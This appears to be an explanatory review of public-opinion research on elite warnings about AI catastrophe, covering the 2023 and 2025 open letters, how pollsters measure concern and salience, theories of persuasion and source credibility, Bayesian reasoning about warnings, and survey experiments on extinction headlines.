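# How elite warnings about AI catastrophe shape public risk perception across countries

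## The warnings, and how public concern about AI is measured

Since 2023, some of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence (AI) and several executives who sell it have publicly warned that it could lead to catastrophe. An elite warning is a public statement of this kind by a prominent scientist, an executive or a laboratory researcher. Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI kills very many people or permanently removes human control, with human extinction as the extreme case.

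Survey researchers have been trying to find out whether ordinary people listen to warnings about AI catastrophe. They need to measure both how worried people already are and how much a warning changes that worry, two things that are easy to confuse. The answers also matter for policy because governments are discussing international rules for AI, which would bind people in Lagos and Jakarta as well as in London. Rules are legitimate when the people living under them believe that the rule-maker has a right to make them, whether or not they like a given rule. That belief probably depends in part on whether people in all these places see a danger that warrants rules.

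### The collective warnings of 2023 and 2025

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit think tank, was the first of the warnings. It was dated 22 March 2023 and reached the press a week later, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. They cited "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase that pollsters soon borrowed. The risks they listed ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", though they did not use the word "extinction".

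The letter calling for a pause got out on social media before the embargo ended, and some people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed, as the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged on 31 March. In total, 31,810 people signed, but the pause never happened. Six months later, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that work on advanced AI was continuing and that one camp of critics accused the signatories of hype, an early sign of how far experts disagree.

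On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was newsworthy because of who signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, together with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. No leader of Meta signed. The signatories proposed no measures. The organisers explain on the center's *Statement on AI Risk* page that they wanted to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. Nearly all the signatories at the top of the list work in North America or Europe, and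 most of the exceptions work in China.

The Future of Life Institute followed with a stronger demand on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence is AI that would far outdo every human at practically every mental task. About 65,000 people signed within the month, according to the Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and its later count passed 134,000. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by eight Nobel laureates and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many signatories came from outside the field, including the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for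 AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement mentions extinction only in its preamble, at the end of a list of worries that starts with economic obsolescence. The condition about public buy-in was new, since neither group of signatories in 2023 had made their request depend on public acceptance. Individuals have also continued to issue warnings, some of them around a resignation in September 2026.

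### Risk perception, concern and salience

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Pollsters usually ask only about the likelihood, and their questions vary widely. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how likely AI was to end humanity, with no time limit. Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults the same question with limits of ten and fifty years, and separately asked them to choose the single most likely cause of extinction. YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes.

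| What the pollster asked about AI and human extinction | Pollster | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat likely, no time limit | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| Among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
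| The single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

These answers do not necessarily conflict. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction in three hundred years, unless nuclear war does so first, would be counted in the 44% but not in the 22%, 9% or 4%.

Concern is how worried people say they are. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned. A parent worried about homework and a programmer worried about redundancy can both give that answer, so it doesn't measure how many people fear a catastrophe. Results also depend on the word used for the feeling. When YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, 47%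 chose "concerned" and 23% chose "scared".

Even direct questions about extinction are ambiguous. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that some may have meant that this was likely, others that it would be terrible if it happened, and others that they felt anxious about it. It therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72% answered a little or not at all.

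YouGov also noticed an inconsistency in its results. Early in the questionnaire, before any particular cause had come up, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% said the same about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be worried about its end in general, so merely mentioning a danger seems to produce some concern. This makes it harder for researchers to measure the effect of a warning, because their question already contains a small one.

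Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's political concerns, and pollsters measure it by making people choose between issues. In its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), the American polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters to pick "the biggest issue facing the country today" from sixteen options, and then the second biggest.

The same person can score high on risk perception and very low on salience. The clearest figures come from a poll of 3,008 registered American voters for the magazine The Argument, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. Most of the 6% must therefore have had something other than extinction in mind.

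The headline's "don't care" is too strong. A voter who can pick only two issues may choose rent and health care and still care about others. People's own explanations support this. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed a survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. It reports the reasons given by a new sample. Among those who disagreed, 36% wrote that other priorities mattered more, while 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Another 22% thought AI was not yet a threat, including one respondent who could not get Siri to take dictation reliably. Many of those who disagreed were therefore disputing how AI risk ranks against other problems, or whether it is a threat yet.

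### The pause question, asked several ways

Support for a policy is distinct from risk perception and does not simply follow it. In an April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, belief in human extinction from AI fell with age, yet the oldest respondents appeared the most willing to pause AI research.

Polls on that proposed pause also show how much results can vary, and how hard it is to say why. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, quoted the leaders' fears, and asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which 69% supported. Rethink Priorities told its respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed and briefly explained why others disagreed, and 51% supported a pause.

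Several differences between the two polls could each account for part of the 18-point gap, so it can't be read simply as the effect of citing a thousand important people. Rethink Priorities' question still mentioned the leaders, but it was vaguer about how many there were and added that others opposed them. It also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, whereas YouGov's respondents could only support, oppose or say they were not sure. The two organisations also drew on different pools of volunteers, adjusted their samples by different statistical methods and asked on different dates.

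In a follow-up between 7 and 11 April, YouGov put its original question to a new sample and got 61%, which removed eight points of the 18-point gap. The wording was the same, but a few days had passed, the new sample covered only citizens, and the pause question now came after a series of questions about human extinction.

In the same follow-up YouGov did something more informative. It assigned each respondent at random to one of three versions of the question:

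| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The pause alone, with no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| More than 1,000 leaders and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| The same, plus critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

### How a survey experiment works

YouGov's three-version test is a survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different texts or questions and compares their answers. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences. Any difference in answers larger than chance would produce must then come from the text. The treatment effect is the average difference in answers between people who saw a message and comparable people who did not. In YouGov's test, the effect of the message about the leaders and their fears was 61 minus 57, or 4 points.

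With roughly 333 people per version, though, the margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 7 or 8 points, so the result is consistent with no effect and also with an effect of 10 points. YouGov's conclusion that the wording seemed to matter little is fair, but it doesn't prove that the leaders had no influence. The test also couldn't isolate a messenger effect, the difference made by who is said to deliver a message when its content stays the same, because the longer version introduced the leaders and their fears together. It measured support for a pause and did not measure whether the leaders had made anyone more worried.

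A made-up example shows how researchers compare studies that use different scales. Suppose 1,000 people rate the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0 to 100, and 500 of them, chosen at random, first read a warning signed by scientists. Those who read nothing give an average of 30, and those who read the warning give 34. The treatment effect is 4 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how widely people's answers scatter. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is 25, then the standardised effect is the treatment effect divided by it:

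4 ÷ 25 = 0.16

Another team might measure concern on a scale from 1 to 5 and find a difference of 0.16 with a standard deviation of 1. The standardised effect is also 0.16, although the raw numbers are very different. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that about 56% of the people who read the warning report more concern than the average among those who did not. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

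Suppose average concern in a second country is 60 without the warning and 61 with it. Concern there is twice as high as in the first country, but the warning raises it only a quarter as much. An average also doesn't show how the change is spread across readers. A treatment effect of 4 points can mean that every reader's score rose by 4, or that one reader in ten rose by 40 and the rest did not change.

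Some studies have no comparison group. In a before-and-after study, researchers question the same people before and after a message, so they can't separate the message's effect from the effects of anything else that happened in between, including having already answered the questions. Any study that shows people a warning may also have a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. Rethink Priorities wrote "some" leaders instead of "more than 1,000" partly to reduce this risk.

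### Which countries count as richer and poorer

All the polls described so far come from the United States. Comparisons across countries usually rely on the World Bank's classification, which sorts economies every July by gross national income per person. High-income countries are currently those above $14,375 a year, measured on 2025 incomes, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). Lower-income countries are those in the Bank's upper-middle, lower-middle and low-income groups.

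Among the countries that international pollsters often survey, the World Bank's high-income group includes the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Poland, Chile, Saudi Arabia and Russia. The upper-middle-income group includes China, Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Turkey, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, and the lower-middle-income group includes India, Pakistan, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria. Six countries, including Vietnam and the Philippines, moved up a group in July 2026, but none of them entered the high-income group, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

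The lower-income label covers a wide range of incomes. Its upper limit is about twelve times the $1,175-a-year ceiling for a low-income country, so a result from China or Brazil is a poor guide to opinion in Uganda or Mozambique.

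## How a warning could change a listener's mind

A warning about AI can change someone's mind only if it reaches them and they believe it. The American political scientist John Zaller built an influential theory of public opinion on those two steps. Other researchers have focused on who gives a warning, how many experts seem to agree with it, or what happens to it as it spreads through newspapers and conversations.

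### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) starts from four premises. People who pay attention to an issue are more likely to encounter and understand messages about it. People resist messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. They seldom have a finished opinion. When a pollster asks a question, they form an answer from the considerations that come to mind most easily, which are often the most recent. According to Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), most people also have mixed views on most political issues, so they can give different answers in different weeks without having reconsidered the issue. This could explain why YouGov's respondents expressed more concern about human extinction once the questionnaire had named a possible cause.

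The chance that a warning changes someone's mind is the chance that she receives it, multiplied by the chance that she accepts it once she has. These made-up figures describe a warning that clashes with its listeners' leanings:

| Attention to the news | Receives the warning | Accepts it, once received | Changes her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% |

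Moderately informed people change their views most. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) describes a similar pattern in the United States during the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war because the pro-war message was more prominent. Highly informed liberals had also picked up a newer anti-war message, and they turned against the war.

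In a survey experiment, everyone in all three groups reads the warning. It then changes the minds of 80% of the least attentive people, the highest share of any group, whereas a real warning would change the minds of only 8% of them. An experiment can therefore find a large effect among people whom real warnings rarely reach.

When elites agree, attentive people have little reason to resist their message. In 1971 President Nixon unexpectedly imposed wage and price controls, and commentators across the political spectrum approved. Support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while the public as a whole became about 10 points more favourable, according to Zaller's chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects*. When elites disagree, Zaller's *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991) treats the public as receiving two opposing streams of messages,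 whose effects depend on how loud each one is and on the listener's values.

AI looks more like the second case. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) describes an online debate that has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. If the two camps aligned with political parties, Zaller's model would predict that the parties' most attentive supporters would move apart in their views. Where parties have not taken clear sides, people lack the information they need to resist a warning on party grounds.

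Zaller later changed his mind about part of the theory. In the book, he gave scientifically minded experts a leading role in starting new political issues. By 2012 he thought that activists, interest groups and ambitious politicians mattered more, citing abortion as an issue where science was "the least part of anyone's motivation". He also took seriously evidence that voters repeat their party's positions to pollsters but give them little weight when they vote. Scientists' warnings could likewise increase the concern people report about AI without making it a political priority.

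### Whether the speaker is credible

Psychologists usually divide credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, as an eCampusOntario textbook does. Hovland and Weiss (1951) reported the classic experiment in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and varied the source named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy. Others saw the same article attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% considered trustworthy.

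Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. For the submarine article, it was 36% with Oppenheimer's name and zero with Pravda's. Trusted sources weren't always more persuasive. The article on the future of cinemas was slightly more persuasive under a movie-gossip columnist's name than under Fortune magazine's. Students learned the facts about equally well whichever name they saw, answering 84% and 82% of the quiz questions correctly, so distrust made them less willing to accept the conclusion without reducing their understanding.

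Four weeks later the gap had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14% from the students' starting opinions. Hovland and Weiss called this a "sleeper effect". They suggested that people gradually stop connecting an argument with its source, so their reason for rejecting it fades faster than the argument does.

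An executive's warning about AI might become more persuasive in the same way, as listeners forget that he sells the technology. But Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people can't think of a speaker and his position separately, and this may be true of the most famous AI warnings. The experiment was also small, with 61 students in its main analysis, and they had to read the articles in class. It had no neutral source for comparison, so Hovland and Weiss couldn't tell whether Oppenheimer's name had made an article more persuasive or Pravda's had made it less so.

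Scientists and executives can both be experts in AI, so the theory predicts that their warnings will affect listeners differently only if listeners consider one group more trustworthy. Surveys of trust in AI scientists and companies can show whether they do.

### Whether experts seem to agree

According to the gateway belief model, people rely on agreement among experts when they are unsure of the facts. Learning that experts agree makes them more convinced and more worried, which makes them more willing to support action. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on 1,104 Americans, comparing people who saw messages about the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change with a control group.

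The messages raised people's estimate of how many scientists agree by 12.8 percentage points. The later steps were much smaller. Each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.07 points more worry on a scale from 0 to 100, plus a little more that came from stronger beliefs that climate change is happening (0.12 × 0.07) and that humans cause it (0.15 × 0.13). Multiplying along the chain gives the total effect on worry:

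12.8 × (0.07 + 0.12 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.13) ≈ 1.3 points

The same calculation for support for public action gives about half a point.

Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, objected that people who saw the messages did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The two findings can be reconciled, because a study of this size would probably miss effects of half a point or one point. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) found a similar result on a larger scale. The messages substantially corrected what people thought scientists believed, but only slightly raised people's own belief.

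The consensus that a warning about AI could report is harder to identify. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, differ from those of specialists by a factor of about ten, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and describe a public debate in which "a few powerful voices" dominate. University College London, where they work, says of the survey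 that researchers "do not speak with one voice".

Broader definitions of catastrophe produce more alarming average estimates of risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%, assuming organisations and governments took no additional measures. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in losses, even if nobody died, and the averages don't show how closely the experts agreed.

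Reporting a survey figure could backfire. Someone who had put the chance of extinction at 10% might be relieved to learn that the median researcher said 5%. The Center for AI Safety avoided this problem by asking signatories to agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority, without estimating its probability. Optimists can also cite expert agreement. In two experiments described in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI research, partly by making people more hopeful.

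### How a warning spreads

Most people hear of a warning second-hand. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues wrote *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm, while serious ones cause little concern. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone through the radioactivity it released, but it led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. Indoor radon and smoking attracted relatively little public interest despite their well-documented dangers.

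According to the social amplification of risk framework, information about a risk passes through "amplification stations", such as scientists, journalists, activist groups, public agencies and friends. Each leaves out part of the message, emphasises another part and passes on a new version. Alarm tends to grow when coverage is extensive, when it is dramatic and when it evokes powerful images, such as the mushroom clouds people associate with nuclear energy. Friends and colleagues can strengthen the alarm or calm it.

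Kasperson and colleagues also argue that the public treats some events as signs of worse to come. They give the example of regulators or corporate officials who resign "in conscience", which may lead people to conclude that the managers are hiding the risks. A researcher who leaves an AI laboratory and publishes a warning fits this description closely.

This account and the gateway belief model predict different effects when experts argue in public. In the gateway model, a sceptical reply to a warning makes people perceive less agreement among experts, which should reduce their worry. Kasperson and colleagues expect such disputes to make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, which increases concern if they already fear it. Researchers could settle this by adding a sceptic's reply to a warning and measuring concern. YouGov's pause experiment included a critics' reply, which made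 almost no difference, but the experiment measured support for a pause, not concern.

Kasperson and colleagues called their account a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether a full theory would ever predict particular public reactions. Because the framework allows for both alarm and indifference, it is compatible with almost any reaction to AI warnings. This makes it more useful as a list of things to measure than as a way to predict how people will react.

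### What a warning is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a warning should move a listener who reasons consistently. Suppose she gives serious danger from AI a 10% chance. She thinks a scientist would issue a warning with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not, since scientists can be wrong. Now imagine 1,000 possible worlds. The danger is real in 100 of them, and the scientist warns in 60 of those. There is no serious danger in the other 900, but he warns in 180 of them anyway. Once she has heard the warning, she must be in one of these 240 worlds, and the danger is real in 60 of them:

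60 ÷ (60 + 180) = 25%

Next she hears from an executive. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records. She suspects that remarks of this kind also advertise the product, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful. She thinks an executive would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it is not. If she had started from 10% and heard only him, her new estimate would be:

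60 ÷ (60 + 450) ≈ 12%

The speaker's warning tells the listener little because he would quite likely have given it anyway. She can conclude this without thinking that he is lying or ignorant.

The calculation is shorter with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The scientist is three times as likely to warn if the danger is real as if it isn't (0.6 ÷ 0.2), so a warning raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second scientist who had reached the same view independently would triple them again, to 9 to 9, or 50%.

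People who sign the same open letter are rarely independent in this sense. They may have read the same papers, worked in the same laboratories and asked one another to sign. A thousand signatures from one circle can be weaker evidence than two warnings from people who have never met. Suppose the listener's estimate is 25% after the first scientist's warning, and she thinks a close colleague will join him with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not. The colleague's signature then raises her estimate only to about 27%. If she thinks the colleague would sign in either case, her estimate stays at 25%, however many such colleagues follow.

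A warning can shift a listener's view more when the speaker gives something up to make it. A listener might think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If she also thinks a well-paid researcher would have a 30% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is real, but only a 5% chance if it is not, a resignation would raise her estimate of the danger to 40%.

Some warnings include a probability, which changes how a listener might revise her own estimate. Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10–25%. A listener who thinks Bengio knows everything she knows, and more, might simply adopt his 20%. Amodei's range may not change her estimate at all, because it starts at the 10% she already believed.

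Few people calculate like this, but evidence suggests that people judge the experts and the message together. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. Among the 847 who received no other information, belief rose on average by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement. They also rated the agreeing scientists as both more skilled and more biased, perhaps because near-unanimity can come from either competence or collusion.

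When the imagined agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of respondents became less convinced. Some of this must be noise, since a two-point step should move belief by only about half a point. But for 26% of respondents, higher agreement lowered belief on average across the whole range. A long list of signatories could also make some readers less convinced, particularly if the signatories all seem to belong to the same circle.

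### Why the effect might differ between countries

These theories give reasons to expect warnings to work better in lower-income countries, and other reasons to expect them to work worse.

A new warning about AI may have a stronger effect in lower-income countries if people there have heard fewer warnings before. Under Zaller's account, someone with one worrying and one reassuring thought about AI goes from 50% worried to 67% when she adds another worrying thought, while someone with five of each goes only from 50% to 55%. In Bayesian terms, a new warning may also give the second person less new evidence, because she may already have heard from the same circle of scientists. The difference might appear only in experiments, though, because people who have heard few warnings may also be the people who won't hear the next one.

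Where people trust scientists more, a scientist's warning would also shift their beliefs more. In the example above, if the listener thought the probability of a scientist warning needlessly was 0.1 rather than 0.2, the warning would raise their estimate from 10% to 40%, rather than to 25%.

The signatories' nationality could weaken a warning's effect. Most of the best-known signatories work in North America, Europe or China. A listener in Kenya might wonder whether scientists in rich countries would call for restrictions to preserve their countries' lead, even without a serious danger. She might also be less likely to hear about the warning from someone she knows.

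Hopes for development could have the same result. People in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain, according to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*. Someone who expects AI to improve schools or medical care has a reason to resist calls to slow it down, but Zaller would expect her to resist only if she sees that the warning threatens those hopes.

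More pressing dangers can make AI a lower priority without making a warning less believable. A person who worries about food prices or armed violence may accept that AI could be catastrophic and still put it near the bottom of her list of concerns. The warning would then have changed her perception of the risk but not its salience.

| Possible reason for a difference | Expected effect in lower-income countries | Result that would support it |
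|---|---|---|
| Less prior exposure | Stronger | Within each country, the warning moves people who have never heard one more than people who have |
| More trust in scientists | Stronger | Countries differ when a scientist signs the warning, but not when it carries no name |
| Foreign messengers | Weaker | The same text moves readers more under a local scientist's name |
| Hopes for development | Weaker | The warning moves people who expect to gain from AI least, in high-income countries too |
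| More pressing dangers | Weaker for salience only | Estimates of the danger rise as much as elsewhere, but AI's rank among issues does not |

Comparing treatment effects between countries would not be enough to choose among these explanations, because several could operate at once and cancel out, so that the average effect looked the same everywhere.

The effect of a warning also depends on people's initial estimates. A warning that triples the odds raises an estimate of 1% by 2 points, 10% by 15 points, 50% by 25 points and 90% by only 6 points. Two countries could therefore show very different treatment effects even if their people trusted scientists equally and had heard the same warnings before. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar initial estimates, and they can test the messenger explanation directly by randomly assigning local and foreign names to the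 messenger.

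## Experiments that show people a catastrophe warning

Researchers have tested AI warnings on the public with survey experiments, in which only some participants see the warning, and with before-and-after studies, in which all of them do. The before-and-after studies have produced more striking numbers, but the experiments are better evidence.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested news headlines on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines about AI in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style or political slant. One group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short lead-in. A second group saw five about harms that AI already causes, such as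 biased decisions and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi ran this design three times in 2024, recruiting through Prolific, an online platform that supplies paid survey participants. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting any answers.

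In Study 1, people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a particular problem. Hoes and Gilardi call this perceived capability, but they later suspected that the question mixed up how probable a disaster is with how bad it would be. So in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, both on scales from 1 to 10. In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact, with capability rated on both the 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales.

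The table shows how headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi give each effect with a P value, the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The effect and its P value imply an approximate 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. Where they round the P value to 0.00, the interval is the widest that rounding allows.

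| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
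| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In both studies that asked about capability, the average rating rose by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, as it would if one reader in four moved up one point and nobody else changed. If the standard deviation was around 1.2, which is plausible for a five-point scale, the standardised effect was about 0.2.

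Both results on the five-point scale remain clearly statistically significant after the P values are adjusted for the number of tests, but the result on the ten-point scale does not. Hoes and Gilardi also report these adjusted values because they preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the messages had no effect, that many tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average.

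The headlines also didn't change the order of people's concerns. Even people who had just read about threats to humanity's existence thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally, although a catastrophe for humanity should be far worse than biased decisions. Perhaps people gave a high rating to anything serious, which left little room on the scale for anything worse.

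The experiments varied the topic of the headlines but not the speaker. They therefore show that reading about catastrophe has some effect, but they can't show whether the speaker matters, for example whether a famous scientist's name adds to the effect.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi wanted to test a common complaint about these warnings, that they distract people from the harm AI is already causing. In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument and describes several critics who make it. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. David Thorstad argues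 that such talk lets technology companies present themselves as safety-minded, which reduces the pressure on them to address the harm they already cause.

If warnings distract individual readers, people who see headlines about extinction should become less worried about bias or lost jobs. In six of the table's seven results for present harms, worry was higher instead. The exception was Study 2, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. This result was borderline significant after adjustment for multiple tests (P = 0.051). When the same question was tested in a larger sample in Study 3, there was a small rise that could easily be chance.

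The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. The difference might arise because half the participants in Study 2 were British, while none in Study 3 were, or because each person in Study 2 rated only one randomly chosen statement about each type of outcome, while everyone in Study 3 rated all of them. On the ten-point scales in Study 3, the intervals extend no lower than about −0.2, so reading such headlines once is unlikely to reduce Americans' average concern about present harms by more than a fifth of a point.

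This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger automatically makes people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about how people prioritize dangers, because a person can give every danger a high rating. In a ranking, one danger can rise only if another falls. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, but they based their published answer on the ratings.

Critics such as Thorstad are also concerned with what companies and governments do. Parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff, even if citizens can worry about several risks at once. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether concern about existential risk draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. It cites Domínguez Hernández and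 colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Hoes's own conclusion is more modest than the title of the journal article. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that people can discuss long-term risks without necessarily losing sight of the harm AI does now.

### From a single sentence to half an hour of reading

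Five headlines take a minute or two to read. Other researchers have tested shorter and longer messages. The longer ones seem to have larger effects, but the studies differ in so many other ways that length may not be the reason.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed people one sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no argument. The study predates ChatGPT, and most people then had never used a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

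An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used whole articles. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, all of whom read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a 405-word imitation news article about AI's risks, and others read one of similar length about its benefits. The control group read nothing further. On a scale from 1 to 7, the article about risks made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative, while the article about benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. The article about risks also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, and the one about benefits raised it by 0.24.

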